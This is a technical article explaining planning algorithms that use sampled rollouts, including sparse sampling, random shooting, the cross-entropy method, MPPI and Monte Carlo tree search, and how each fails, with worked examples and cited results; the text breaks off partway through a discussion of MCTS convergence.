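# Planning by sampled rollouts in large action spaces, and how it fails

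## Exhaustive search and sampled search

In artificial intelligence and operations research, planning means choosing actions by using a model to predict their outcomes. An exhaustive planner evaluates every sequence of actions, and every possible outcome of each, up to a fixed depth. This works only for small problems. In larger ones, a planner samples some candidate actions, simulates where they lead, scores the results and picks the best, so its choice depends partly on which actions it happened to sample.

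### The planning problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, rewards (the numbers an agent collects as it acts), and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, which is the probability-weighted average over all possible sequences of events. The horizon, H, is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The process usually continues past the horizon, so the planner also needs a score for the states where it stops, and that score may differ from their true value.

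For a small problem, the model can be a full table of probabilities. For large problems, *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) assumes only a "generative model", a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and one randomly drawn next state. A simulator gives less information than the table because it returns samples instead of probabilities, but it gives more than real experience because the planner can sample from the same state any number of times.

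### Backward induction

Suppose a driver must choose between a mountain road and a valley road and then, on seeing the conditions, must either press on or turn off. The trip ends there, with these scores:

| Road | Conditions | Probability | Press on | Turn off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | Clear | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Mountain | Snow | 0.1 | −60 | −50 |
| Valley | Light traffic | 0.5 | 8 | 0 |
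| Valley | Heavy traffic | 0.5 | −2 | 4 |

Backward induction starts with the last decision. In each row the driver would take the better of the two actions, so the rows are worth 10, −50, 8 and 4. The mountain road is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and the valley road is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. The driver should therefore take the valley road, then press on in light traffic and turn off in heavy traffic.

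The same alternation of averaging and maximising works at any depth. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues (2013), in *Monte Carlo *-Minimax Search*, write it as a recursion for games with dice. At the player's own turn, with d steps left to search, the value of a state s is

$$V_d(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{d-1}(s'),$$

where P is the probability of reaching s′ after action a, and $V_0$ is the score at the depth limit. At an opponent's turn a minimum replaces the maximum. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, works through a tiny case without dice: White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6. White plays the move worth +1.

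This procedure guarantees the best plan only relative to the model, the horizon and the score. If the true probability of snow were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the mountain road would be worth 8.8, and a correct calculation from the table would have led to the worse road. A score can also mislead. Shannon points out that in the middle of an exchange of queens, a simple count of pieces puts White a queen ahead, one move before Black recaptures.

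Stopping the search at a horizon also causes errors, which chess programmers call the horizon effect. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives a position in which Black cannot save the queen but can delay losing it by pushing pawns into the path of the attacking bishop. In a search eight moves deep, counting both sides' moves, Black might appear to save the queen by giving up four pawns, when in fact Black loses the queen after the pawns are gone.

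### The size of the tree, and what pruning saves

Shannon also estimated how long a complete search of chess would take. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a pair of moves, one by each side, gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 pairs gives $10^{120}$ variations. A machine that checked one variation per microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

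Exhaustive search is infeasible even for much shorter problems. With 1,000 actions at each of 10 steps, there are $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ sequences, and a million samples cover at most a fraction $10^{-24}$ of them. If each action also has ten possible outcomes, the tree has $10^{40}$ endpoints. In continuous problems, such as steering a vehicle, a planner cannot list all the states or actions, as *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) notes.

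Some of this work is provably unnecessary. In Shannon's small tree, suppose the program has established that White's first move secures +1 and has started on the second. Once it finds the Black reply worth −7, it can drop the second move, because Black can hold White to −7 or less there and the first move is already better. The skipped replies could lower the second move's value further but could not raise it.

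Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. It carries two bounds, alpha for what the maximising player can already secure and beta for what the minimising player can already hold that player to, and it abandons a branch once the branch cannot produce a value between them. The move it returns is as good as the one full search returns. Marsland cites Knuth and Moore's proof that, with W moves per position and depth D, the search must still visit at least

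$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

endpoints, a figure it reaches when it happens to try the best move first everywhere. For chess, with W = 35 and D = 6, that cuts 1.8 billion endpoints to 85,749. For a game with 1,000 moves and a depth of 10 the best case is still about $2 \times 10^{15}$, or some 63 years at one per microsecond.

This kind of pruning also works for chance outcomes if the planner knows the lowest and highest possible scores. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate Star1, the standard method, with three equally likely outcomes and scores between −10 and +10. Earlier search has shown that only an average between 4 and 5 would matter. The first outcome is worth 2. Star1 counts each unexamined outcome as −10 for the lower bound and +10 for the upper bound, so the average must lie between (2 − 10 − 10)/3 = −6 and (2 + 10 + 10)/3 ≈ 7.3. The average could still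 fall between 4 and 5, so the search continues. If the second outcome were worth 0 or less, the average could not exceed 4, and the program could stop without examining the third.

### The sampled planner

A sampled planner gives up such proofs for speed. Its loop has four steps:

1. Propose: draw n candidates, each an action or a sequence of actions, from a proposal distribution.
2. Simulate: run the model m times from each candidate, for up to H steps. One such run is a rollout.
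3. Score: assign a number to the end of each rollout and average the m numbers for each candidate.
4. Select: take the candidate with the highest average.

The agent acts, observes the new state and plans again, until it has made T decisions. Each decision takes about n × m × H simulated steps, a number that grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. Two more quantities describe the danger in a problem: p, the share of the proposal distribution that consists of catastrophic actions, and r, the probability that a given action has a catastrophic outcome.

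A sample covering $10^{-24}$ of the possible sequences has almost no chance of including one particular sequence, but it may be large enough to include a good one. A million independent draws will include at least one from the best 0.001% of the proposal distribution with probability above 0.9999, however many sequences there are. Sampling therefore works well when there are many good plans, and badly when success depends on one particular sequence.

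The simplest version rolls out every legal action instead of proposing actions at random. Tesauro and Galperin (2025) applied it to backgammon in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, which dates from 1996. For each legal move, their program played the game to the end many times with random dice, using a fixed base policy to choose both sides' later moves. It averaged the points won or lost and played the move with the highest average.

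A typical position offers about 20 moves, and rival moves often differ by only 0.01 points. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that comparing them takes 10,000 or more rollouts per move, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts. If single games vary by about one point, 10,000 of them leave a typical error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. To save time, their program dropped moves whose running averages had fallen far enough behind, which reduced the total from hundreds of thousands of rollouts per decision to several tens of thousands. Unlike alpha-beta, this statistical pruning can discard the best move after a run of unlucky dice rolls.

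Rollouts still improved play greatly. A simple neural network that lost 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, Tesauro's much stronger backgammon program, lost only 0.01 points per game when it chose its moves by rollouts.

### Three places where sampling replaces enumeration

A planner can use sampling to choose which actions to try, which outcomes to simulate for them, and how to continue each simulation. Each use of sampling causes different errors, and more computation does not remove all of them.

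A planner that never proposes the valley road will take the mountain road, worth 4 instead of 6, however many rollouts it runs. Sampling actions can leave out the best action, as it does here, or a disastrous one. A backgammon planner avoids this problem because 20 moves are few enough to try them all.

Early in computer chess, Shannon proposed that a machine follow only selected variations, as masters do. He cited an experiment in which one master considered 44 positions before choosing a move. But he warned that the screening must not discard moves that only look bad, such as one that offers a piece the opponent cannot safely take. Marsland reviewed later programs that dropped unpromising moves in this way and judged the practice "error prone and dangerous".

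There is also no general remedy. Kearns and colleagues describe a binary tree of depth $H$ with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf and none elsewhere. Any planner that has only a simulator must call it on the order of $2^H$ times to find a near-optimal policy for this tree.

**Outcomes.** Five rollouts of the mountain road all miss the snow with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The average then falls between 9 and 10, above anything the valley road can score, so the planner takes the mountain road. Star1 would have counted the unseen outcome at its worst possible score, whereas a sample average gives it no weight. Such errors shrink as m grows, but a small r can require a very large m.

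Kearns and colleagues' sparse sampling algorithm tries all k actions at every step but samples only C next states for each, then works backwards through the resulting tree as before. They proved that its running time is of order $(kC)^H$, which does not depend on the number of states in the world. The algorithm works because a small sample can estimate the average value of the next states well even when it gives a poor picture of their distribution.

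The required C grows with the square of the largest possible value, so a problem with enormous losses needs far more samples for the same accuracy. The proven sample counts are high even when the stakes are modest. In the version that Lanctot and colleagues prove for games, with 20 actions, two steps and scores between −1 and 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.2 with 95% confidence takes about 5,500 samples per action, although they found that far fewer were enough to play well in practice. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) explains that sparse sampling draws its next states from a supplied model, and that its guarantee covers only the value of the resulting policy under that model.

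Sampling outcomes does not reduce the number of actions. When outcomes are deterministic, one draw per action is enough, so the sparse tree is the same as the full tree and still contains all $10^{30}$ sequences.

**Continuation.** A rollout needs a rule for choosing actions after the candidate action, and a poor rule biases the result. Suppose the driver's planner rolls out each road and then presses on or turns off at random. With unlimited rollouts, the mountain road averages 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × (−55) = 3.05 and the valley road averages 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The planner picks the mountain road with complete statistical confidence. It is wrong because the valley road is better only if the driver responds sensibly to the traffic, which the random rollouts don't simulate.

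Even so, rollouts have a guarantee that many other shortcuts lack. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that, by the policy improvement theorem, choosing each action by its exact expected value under a base policy does at least as well as following the base policy. Acting at random throughout is worth 2.775 to the driver. Planning by rollouts at both steps is worth 4, since the driver takes the mountain road but then responds properly to what is found there. The best possible value is 6. The guarantee applies to exact averages, so noise can undo it when m is small. It also does not cover looking ahead with an arbitrary score in place of a policy's true value.

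In the backgammon experiments, the results depended heavily on the quality of the base policy. On about 800 test positions, rollouts with random play cut the average loss per move from 0.330 points to 0.131. Rollouts with the simple neural network cut it from 0.040 to 0.0124, less than a tenth of the loss that remained with random play, even though both programs chose among the same legal moves.

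Stronger networks were too slow to play every game out, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped their rollouts after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's own estimate of the position as the score. Any bias in the estimate therefore affects the score. For TD-Gammon's network, the loss still fell from 0.0120 to 0.00181, but they were somewhat suspicious of this result because the same network had produced the data used to grade the moves.

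## Sampling whole action sequences

A candidate can be a complete plan, which is a list of H actions, one for each step. The planner fixes the whole list before the agent takes the first action. Random shooting samples every list from the same distribution. The cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI) sample in rounds, and after each round they move the distribution towards the lists that scored well.

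### Random shooting

Random shooting is the basic form of sampled planning. In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017), a neural network serves as the model, and the planner picks the sequence with the highest total predicted reward. The method is still used as a baseline because it has so few parts. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) uses it to study model training because the dynamics model is then the only learned component and the results depend on its accuracy.

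A short calculation gives the number of draws it needs. Call the best fraction f of the proposal distribution good enough. One draw misses that fraction with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-f)^n$. To keep the chance of missing at or below δ, the planner needs

$$(1-f)^n \le \delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

Dividing by ln(1 − f) reverses the inequality because ln(1 − f) is negative. To draw at least one plan from the top 1% with 95% probability, f = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which gives 298.1, so 299 draws are needed. The top 0.1% requires 2,995 draws. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of possible plans, but the guarantee assumes that the scores rank the plans correctly.

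However, a plan can rank high and still have a low value. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is worth 100 and the rest are worth between 0 and 1. With 299 draws, the planner very probably finds a plan in the top 1%, but it has only a 26% chance of finding one worth 100.

A high rank is also weaker evidence that a plan is close to the best one as plans get longer, even when value changes smoothly. If plans consist of d numbers and are spread evenly over a ball, with the best plan at the centre and value falling with distance from it, the best 1% fill a smaller ball whose radius is $0.01^{1/d}$ times the full radius. With one number per plan, a top-1% plan lies within 1% of the full radius from the centre. With ten steps of two numbers each, so d = 20, it can lie up to 79% of the way to the edge, and with d = 100, up to 95%.

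Plan length hurts random shooting most when every step has to be right. If a tenth of the actions are acceptable at each of 10 steps, a uniformly drawn plan is acceptable throughout with probability $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$, and a 95% chance of finding such a plan takes about 30 billion draws. A planner that could recognise an acceptable action as soon as it drew it would need only 51 draws per step, or 510 in all, for the same 95% chance. Random shooting cannot do this because it compares only finished plans, and one fatal action gives a plan a bad score even if the other nine are good.

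One response is to sample from a better distribution. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) finds that uniform sampling may be enough for small action spaces and short sequences, and otherwise draws each action from a normal distribution centred on the action a trained policy would take. CEM and MPPI need no trained policy because they use the scores of sampled sequences to adjust the distribution.

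### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein developed CEM to simulate rare events, and *Cross-Entropy method*, a paper on the method's convergence problems, explains how it became an optimiser: good plans are themselves rare events under a random draw. The planner keeps a normal distribution for each number in the plan, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. In each round it draws n plans, keeps the K best, called the elites, and fits the distribution to them:

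$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{elites}} a^{(i)}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{elites}} \left(a^{(i)} - \mu_{\text{new}}\right)^2,$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the i-th plan. After the last round, the mean usually serves as the plan.

In a small example, a plan is two pushes of a cart, first east and then north. The target is 3 units east and 1 unit north, and the score is the squared distance from it, so lower is better. The planner starts with both means at 0 and both standard deviations at 2, draws six plans and keeps three.

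| Plan | East | North | Cost | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | yes |
| B | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.25 | yes |
| C | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.00 | yes |
| D | 0.5 | −2.0 | 15.25 | no |
| E | −1.0 | 0.5 | 16.25 | no |
| F | −2.5 | −1.0 | 34.25 | no |

The elites average 2.0 east and 1.0 north, and this average becomes the new mean. The new mean has a cost of 1, compared with 10 for the old mean and 1.25 for the best plan sampled. The standard deviations shrink to 0.82 and 1.08, so the second round searches a smaller area around a better centre.

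The shrinking is also the method's main danger. Suppose a much better spot lies 3 units west but is so narrow that none of the six plans touched it. Before the update, a push at least that far west was 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and came up in about 7% of draws. Afterwards it is 6.1 standard deviations away and comes up in about one draw in two billion, so the planner has in effect stopped searching there after one round of six plans. The same update can also move the proposals towards catastrophic actions if those happen to score well.

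*Online variants of the cross-entropy method* (2008) studies CEM on plans made of yes-or-no choices, where the planner keeps a probability of "yes" for each choice. Extending an argument by Costa, Jones and Kroese, it shows that every such probability converges to 0 or 1. A probability can still converge to the wrong value. Suppose the best plan needs a "yes" somewhere, the planner starts with an even chance of drawing it, and each round without a "yes" halves that chance. With one draw per round, the probability of never drawing a "yes" is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × …, or about 0.29. More draws per round make this much less likely but never impossible.

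The cross-entropy method needs extra conditions or a changed algorithm to converge to the best plan. *Cross-Entropy method* reports that attempted proofs assumed that plan scores are deterministic and that the sampling distribution can concentrate entirely on the optimum. It gives simple counterexamples to show that the classical method needs both conditions. *Cross-Entropic Learning of a Machine for the Decision* credits Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein with global convergence results that depend on refining the method, particularly the share of plans it keeps. *A Cross Entropy based Optimization Algorithm with Global Convergence Guarantees* (2018) uses a mixture that gives weight λ to the starting distribution and 1 − λ to the current one, so distant plans stay possible in every round. But finding one through the λ share is still random shooting and requires the sample sizes that the top-fraction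 formula implies.

The versions used today have no such guarantee. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) states that CEM may miss the global optimum when the cost has several local minima, and that it becomes harder to apply as the action space grows.

### Model predictive path integral control

MPPI makes no cut between elites and the rest. It gives every plan a weight that falls exponentially with its cost $J_i$, and moves the mean to the weighted average:

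$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-J_i/\tau}\, a^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-J_i/\tau}}.$$

The temperature τ controls how much more weight goes to better-scoring plans. The standard version keeps the spread of the samples fixed, so unlike CEM, it does not narrow its search.

With τ = 1, the rule gives plan A 72% of the weight among the six cart plans, B 26% and C 2%, and the new mean is 2.25 east and 0.98 north. With τ = 0.1, plan A gets nearly all the weight, so the new mean is essentially plan A. At a very low temperature, MPPI therefore moves to the best plan it has sampled.

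Averaging good plans can produce a bad one. A robot facing a pillar can pass it on the left or the right, but if each route gets half the weight, the average plan runs into the pillar. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) says that MPPI "naturally" handles costs with several separate minima. Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, describe its trouble with several global optima as well known. The pillar example supports them, because MPPI gives weight to both routes but the agent carries out their average. CEM can fail in the same way when its elites include plans from both sides.

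Until recently, convergence proofs for MPPI covered little more than quadratic costs with infinitely many samples, as the survey *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports. In *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026) show that the MPPI update is exactly a gradient step on a smoothed version of the cost. If the planner could compute the averages exactly and took small enough steps, the smoothed cost would never rise and its gradient would tend to zero. This guarantee covers the ordinary full-size step when the set of permitted plans is less than about 3.5 sampling standard deviations across. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation--Maximization* (2026) proves convergence using the theory of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical algorithm, and finds a linear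 rate close to a solution. Under either result, the planner may still converge to a local optimum, since the gradient is zero there too.

Fiedler and Borghi prove convergence to the best plan under stronger conditions. There must be a single best plan, and plans at any given distance from it must be worse by a definite margin. For any starting region around the best plan, the exact version of MPPI then converges to a point near the best plan if the temperature is low enough, even if there are local optima in between.

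Their example shows how much the spread of the draws matters. The plan is one number, y, and its cost is the smaller of $\tfrac{1}{2}y^2$ and $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(y-3)^2$. The best plan is y = 0, but there is also a local minimum at y = 3, where the cost is 1. Starting from y = 4 and drawing with a standard deviation of 0.35, exact MPPI settled near 3 at all three temperatures they tried. With a standard deviation of 1, it moved towards 0. This is because a draw from y = 3 has a cost below 1 only if it falls below about 1.41, which happens to three draws in a million with the narrow spread and to 5.6% with the wide one. A lower temperature can give such rare draws all the influence, but a planner with a few hundred samples will almost never draw one.

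Fiedler and Borghi also show that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, a sufficient number of samples grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-d}$, where ε is the permitted distance from the best plan and d is again how many numbers the plan contains. With ten steps of two numbers each, halving ε multiplies the sample size by $2^{20}$, about a million. This is an upper bound, and the planner may need far fewer samples in practice, but the bound's exponent grows in proportion to the horizon even in one of the easiest problems in control.

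### Fixed plans and replanning

More samples do nothing about a different weakness. A fixed list of actions cannot depend on what the agent will see on the way. The driver who had to choose between the mountain road and the valley road has four such lists:

| Fixed plan | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Mountain, press on | 3.0 |
| Mountain, turn off | 3.1 |
| Valley, press on | 3.0 |
| Valley, turn off | 2.0 |

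Even with unlimited candidates and rollouts, a planner that samples whole action sequences picks "mountain, turn off", worth 3.1. The best reactive plan, worth 6, takes the valley road and then chooses the next action based on the traffic. A fixed action sequence can't include that choice, so the planner undervalues the valley road.

A fixed action sequence cannot adapt to how its earlier actions turn out, even when the model represents chance explicitly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) runs action sequences through a model that predicts a spread of possible trajectories. Each sequence's score therefore accounts for chance, but its later actions are the same in every trajectory.

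The usual remedy is model predictive control, in which the agent carries out only the first action before it plans again. The driver still takes the mountain road but then responds to the conditions there, which raises the expected score from 3.1 to 4. The score remains below 6 because replanning corrects only the second decision, and the driver still chooses the road without taking into account the ability to react later.

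Replanning also limits the effect of model errors. Small prediction errors build up over a long simulated run, so *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) replans at every step, starting each new plan from the observed state instead of a predicted one. This doesn't correct errors that the model makes every time. If the model predicts solid floor where there is a ledge, the agent will walk off it even if it replans before each step, and the observation that would correct the prediction will arrive too late. Replanning also doesn't extend the horizon, so the planner can't detect a danger beyond step H until the agent has come closer, when it may be unable to turn back.

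A sequence of good decisions may also fail to produce good behaviour. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* points out that convergence within one planning step does not imply closed-loop stability, where the state stays under control as the agent acts and replans. It calls stability guarantees for this family of methods an open problem. *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) studies this problem for linear systems whose dynamics do not change over time, which excludes most robots.

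Frequent replanning takes more computation, so papers differ in how often they do it. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) runs 15 rounds of CEM with 300 candidates and 10 elites, then carries out only the first action of the resulting plan. Maes and colleagues use 300 candidates, 30 elites and up to 30 rounds to plan 25 time steps ahead, then carry out the whole plan before planning again.

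### Success rates in learned world models

Two experiments from 2026 measured how well these planners reach distant goals when they use a world model, a neural network that has learned from images to predict what actions do. The agent receives an image of the goal, and the planner scores each plan by how close its predicted final state is to that goal in the network's internal representation.

Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, compared CEM with gradient-based planners on several tasks, including Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They tuned each planner separately for every horizon and ran 500 trials per setting. On Push-T, CEM succeeded in 100% of trials at a horizon of 10, 76% at 30, 30.2% at 50 and 2.8% at 80. A trial counted as a success if the plan reached the goal inside the learned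 model, so a gap between the model and the real task cannot explain the decline. The search is the more likely cause. Successful runs often have to move away from the goal first, and a planner that favors quick improvement tends to miss them. Length matters less on easier tasks. In a simple maze, CEM still succeeded in every trial at a horizon of 30.

Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-JEPA*, gave several planners the same budget of 9,000 simulated plans per decision. CEM and MPPI spent it on 30 rounds of 300 candidates, and random shooting on a single round of 9,000, which is enough for a plan in the top 0.034% with 95% probability. The agent then acted in the simulated environment itself. It carried out each plan to the end, and could plan at most twice per episode, so these results include very little replanning. With CEM, average success over four tasks and three world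 models fell from 87% for goals 20 steps away to 42% for goals 80 steps away. On Push-T, with the world model of Maes and colleagues, the planners compared as follows:

| Planner | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 96% | 64% | 24% | 6% |
| MPPI | 84% | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| Random shooting | 79% | 38% | 17% | 9% |

Each figure averages three training runs of 100 episodes. CEM's refinement clearly helps with near goals, but not at 80 steps, where a plan consists of 160 numbers. At that distance, the planners differ by hardly more than the variation between training runs. Over all four tasks and distances, CEM beat random shooting by only 3 percentage points.

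A larger budget may not solve the problem either. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) tested 12 configurations of CEM whose budgets differed by a factor of up to 500. No configuration was both faster and more successful than GC-IDM, a learned goal-conditioned alternative to search, in any of the four environments.

Couso Coddou and colleagues gained more by changing what the planner samples. Random actions do not resemble the world model's training data, so its predictions for them are unreliable, and a planner that picks the best prediction is easily misled. They trained a decoder that turns random numbers into short action sequences resembling the training data, and had the same planners search over those numbers instead. CEM's average success at 80 steps rose from 42% to 62%. For a four-legged robot in a maze, with goals two cells away, it rose from 0.4% to 38%. Refining the candidates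 could still reduce success. In a task with two connected rooms and goals 80 steps away, a single round of random shooting over the decoder's sequences succeeded in 94% of episodes, compared with 69% for 30 rounds of CEM.

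## Monte Carlo tree search and how slowly it can converge

Random shooting compares only finished plans, so it keeps no record of the good steps in a plan that fails later. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps results for each step separately, and its later actions can depend on the states that earlier actions lead to. Suitable versions find the best action given enough rollouts, but some problems require impractically many. In a 20-step example below, a search in the style of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, needs more than $10^{77}$ rollouts. Breadth-first search, which examines the tree level by level, needs about a million steps.

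### The four phases

MCTS starts with a tree that contains only the current state and repeats four phases until time runs out.

1. Selection: starting from the root, the planner picks an action at each node by a formula that uses the results of earlier rollouts. The simulator draws the next state, and the planner moves down until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built.
2. Expansion: it adds a node for the new position.
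3. Simulation: it plays on from there with a simple policy, to the end or to a cut-off, and scores the result. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero use a neural network's estimate of the new position instead.
4. Backup: it adds the score and one visit to every node and action on the path.

In the driver's problem, suppose the planner selects the valley road and the simulator draws heavy traffic for the first time. The planner adds this situation to the tree, presses on and gets −2. The backup records the −2 for both heavy traffic and the valley road. On a later visit the planner tries turning off, gets 4, and then mostly turns off in heavy traffic. In light traffic it learns to press on. The tree can therefore represent the reactive plan worth 6, unlike a fixed action list.

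The valley's average therefore changes during the search. While the planner's choices after the first are still close to random, the valley has the lower average, as it did with random rollouts, even though it is the better road. Its average climbs towards 6 only as those later choices improve. Until then, the planner has to keep trying the valley anyway, and the selection formula determines how often it does.

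### Selection by UCT and by a policy prior

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treat each node as a multi-armed bandit, a gambling machine with several arms that pay out at unknown rates. Their algorithm, UCT, selects the action i with the largest value of

$$\bar X_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N_i}},$$

where $\bar X_i$ is the average score of the rollouts through action i, $N_i$ is the number of those rollouts, and N is the number of visits to the node. The second term is a bonus for actions with few visits. It shrinks as the planner tries an action and grows slowly while the planner neglects it. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true mean exceeds the average plus the bonus with probability at most $N^{-4}$.

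Suppose a node has two actions and every rollout ends in a win (1) or a loss (0). Action A has won 6 of 10 rollouts and action B 2 of 4, so N = 14. The next selections could go as follows:

| N | A: wins/visits | A: average + bonus | B: wins/visits | B: average + bonus | Selected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6/10 | 1.33 | 2/4 | 1.65 | B | loss |
| 15 | 6/10 | 1.34 | 2/5 | 1.44 | B | loss |
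| 16 | 6/10 | 1.34 | 2/6 | 1.29 | A | win |
| 17 | 7/11 | 1.35 | 2/6 | 1.31 | A | |

At first the planner selects B despite its lower average, because four visits are weak evidence of its value. After two losses, it returns to A. When time runs out, UCT drops the bonus and returns the action with the highest average.

Monte Carlo tree search saves work by spending fewer rollouts on poor actions. Kocsis and Szepesvári point out that if a planner could ignore half of the actions at each of $D$ levels, its work would fall by a factor of $2^D$.

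The formula expects scores between 0 and 1, so a planner has to rescale other scores. If a very large loss is possible, rescaling shrinks the ordinary differences between scores, and the planner needs many more visits to detect them. The driver's scores run from −60 to 10, so the 2-point difference between the roads becomes 0.029 after rescaling. The bonus stays above that gap until the planner has tried each road about 27,000 times. If the scores ran only from −2 to 10, about 500 visits to each road would be enough.

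AlphaGo and its successors use a different bonus. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, give its general form as

$$\bar X_i + c_{\text{puct}}\, P_i\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{N_i + 1},$$

where $P_i$ is the policy prior, a learned probability that steers the search towards likely good actions, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a small constant such as 2 or 4.

With $c_{\text{puct}}$ = 2 and priors of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the first row of the table changes to 1.14 for A and 0.80 for B, so the planner selects A. If A's average stays at 0.6, the planner selects A 16 times in a row before it tries B again. With the priors reversed, B leads by 1.70 to 0.74. A low prior can also keep an action out of the search for a long time. The planner would take about 92,000 rollouts to first try an action with a prior of 0.001 and a starting average of 0 if that action's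 only rival averaged 0.6.

### Convergence proofs

The sparse sampling algorithm of Kearns, Mansour and Ng has the cleanest guarantee for planning with a simulator. With k actions and C sampled outcomes for each, it needs computation of order $(kC)^H$, which does not depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the horizon H. Kocsis and Szepesvári give the tree size needed when rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. To get within ε of the best value, the depth must be proportional to $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ and the width to $\frac{k}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$. With two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and the constants of proportionality set to 1, the tree has 46 levels and 200 branches at each node, or about $10^{106}$ endpoints. Kocsis and Szepesvári add that nobody had shown whether the bound could be improved.

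Sparse sampling samples every action equally often. Adaptive multistage sampling, which inspired MCTS, uses bandit bonuses to decide which actions to sample. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) gives its complexity as also $(kC)^H$, where C is now the number of samples per state, and gives an error of order $H \ln C / C$. The algorithm is easier to analyse than UCT because it works depth-first. It finishes the sampling below an action before it uses the result, so the choice at each node is a bandit problem in which each action's rewards have a fixed distribution.

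In UCT the nodes all update their estimates at the same time, and the rewards drift as the valley's average did. Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed that UCT converges nonetheless. Their theorem covers problems with a finite horizon, finitely many actions and rewards between 0 and 1, with the bonus multiplied by the horizon. According to the theorem, the error in the estimated value at the root shrinks as $\ln N / N$, and the probability of choosing the wrong action falls to zero at a polynomial rate. They argue by induction from the bottom of the tree that if the averages at one level settle quickly, so do the averages one level up. The paper omits most of the proofs for lack of space.

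Polynomial convergence can still be very slow. In the bound on UCT's probability of choosing the wrong action, the number of rollouts N has the exponent $-\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta}{36}\right)^2$, where Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best and ρ is an unspecified positive constant. With Δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the exponent is about −0.000004, so halving the bound requires $2^{259{,}200}$ times as many rollouts. UCT may do far better than the bound, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of how many rollouts a real decision needs.

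The proof also has a gap, which Shah, Xie and Xu (2022) explain in detail in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The induction needs large deviations of each node's average to become exponentially unlikely. To show this, Kocsis and Szepesvári apply a lemma that requires conditional independence, which the rewards in a search tree do not have. A simple repair is unlikely to work, because the exponential property can fail even for a single bandit with fixed payouts.

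A rare run of early losses can keep the planner away from the best action for a long time, because the logarithm in the exploration bonus grows so slowly. Suppose the best action wins 60% of the time and its rival always returns 0.5. The best action loses its first $s$ rollouts with probability $0.4^s$. Its average is then 0, and the planner returns to it only when the bonus $\sqrt{2\ln N/s}$ exceeds 0.5, which takes at least $e^{s/8}$ visits. The probability of a delay of length $N$ therefore falls as a power of $N$, about $N^{-7.3}$, rather than exponentially.

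Shah and colleagues replace the logarithm with a power of N. In the simplest case their bonus is proportional to

$$\frac{N^{1/4}}{N_i^{1/2}},$$

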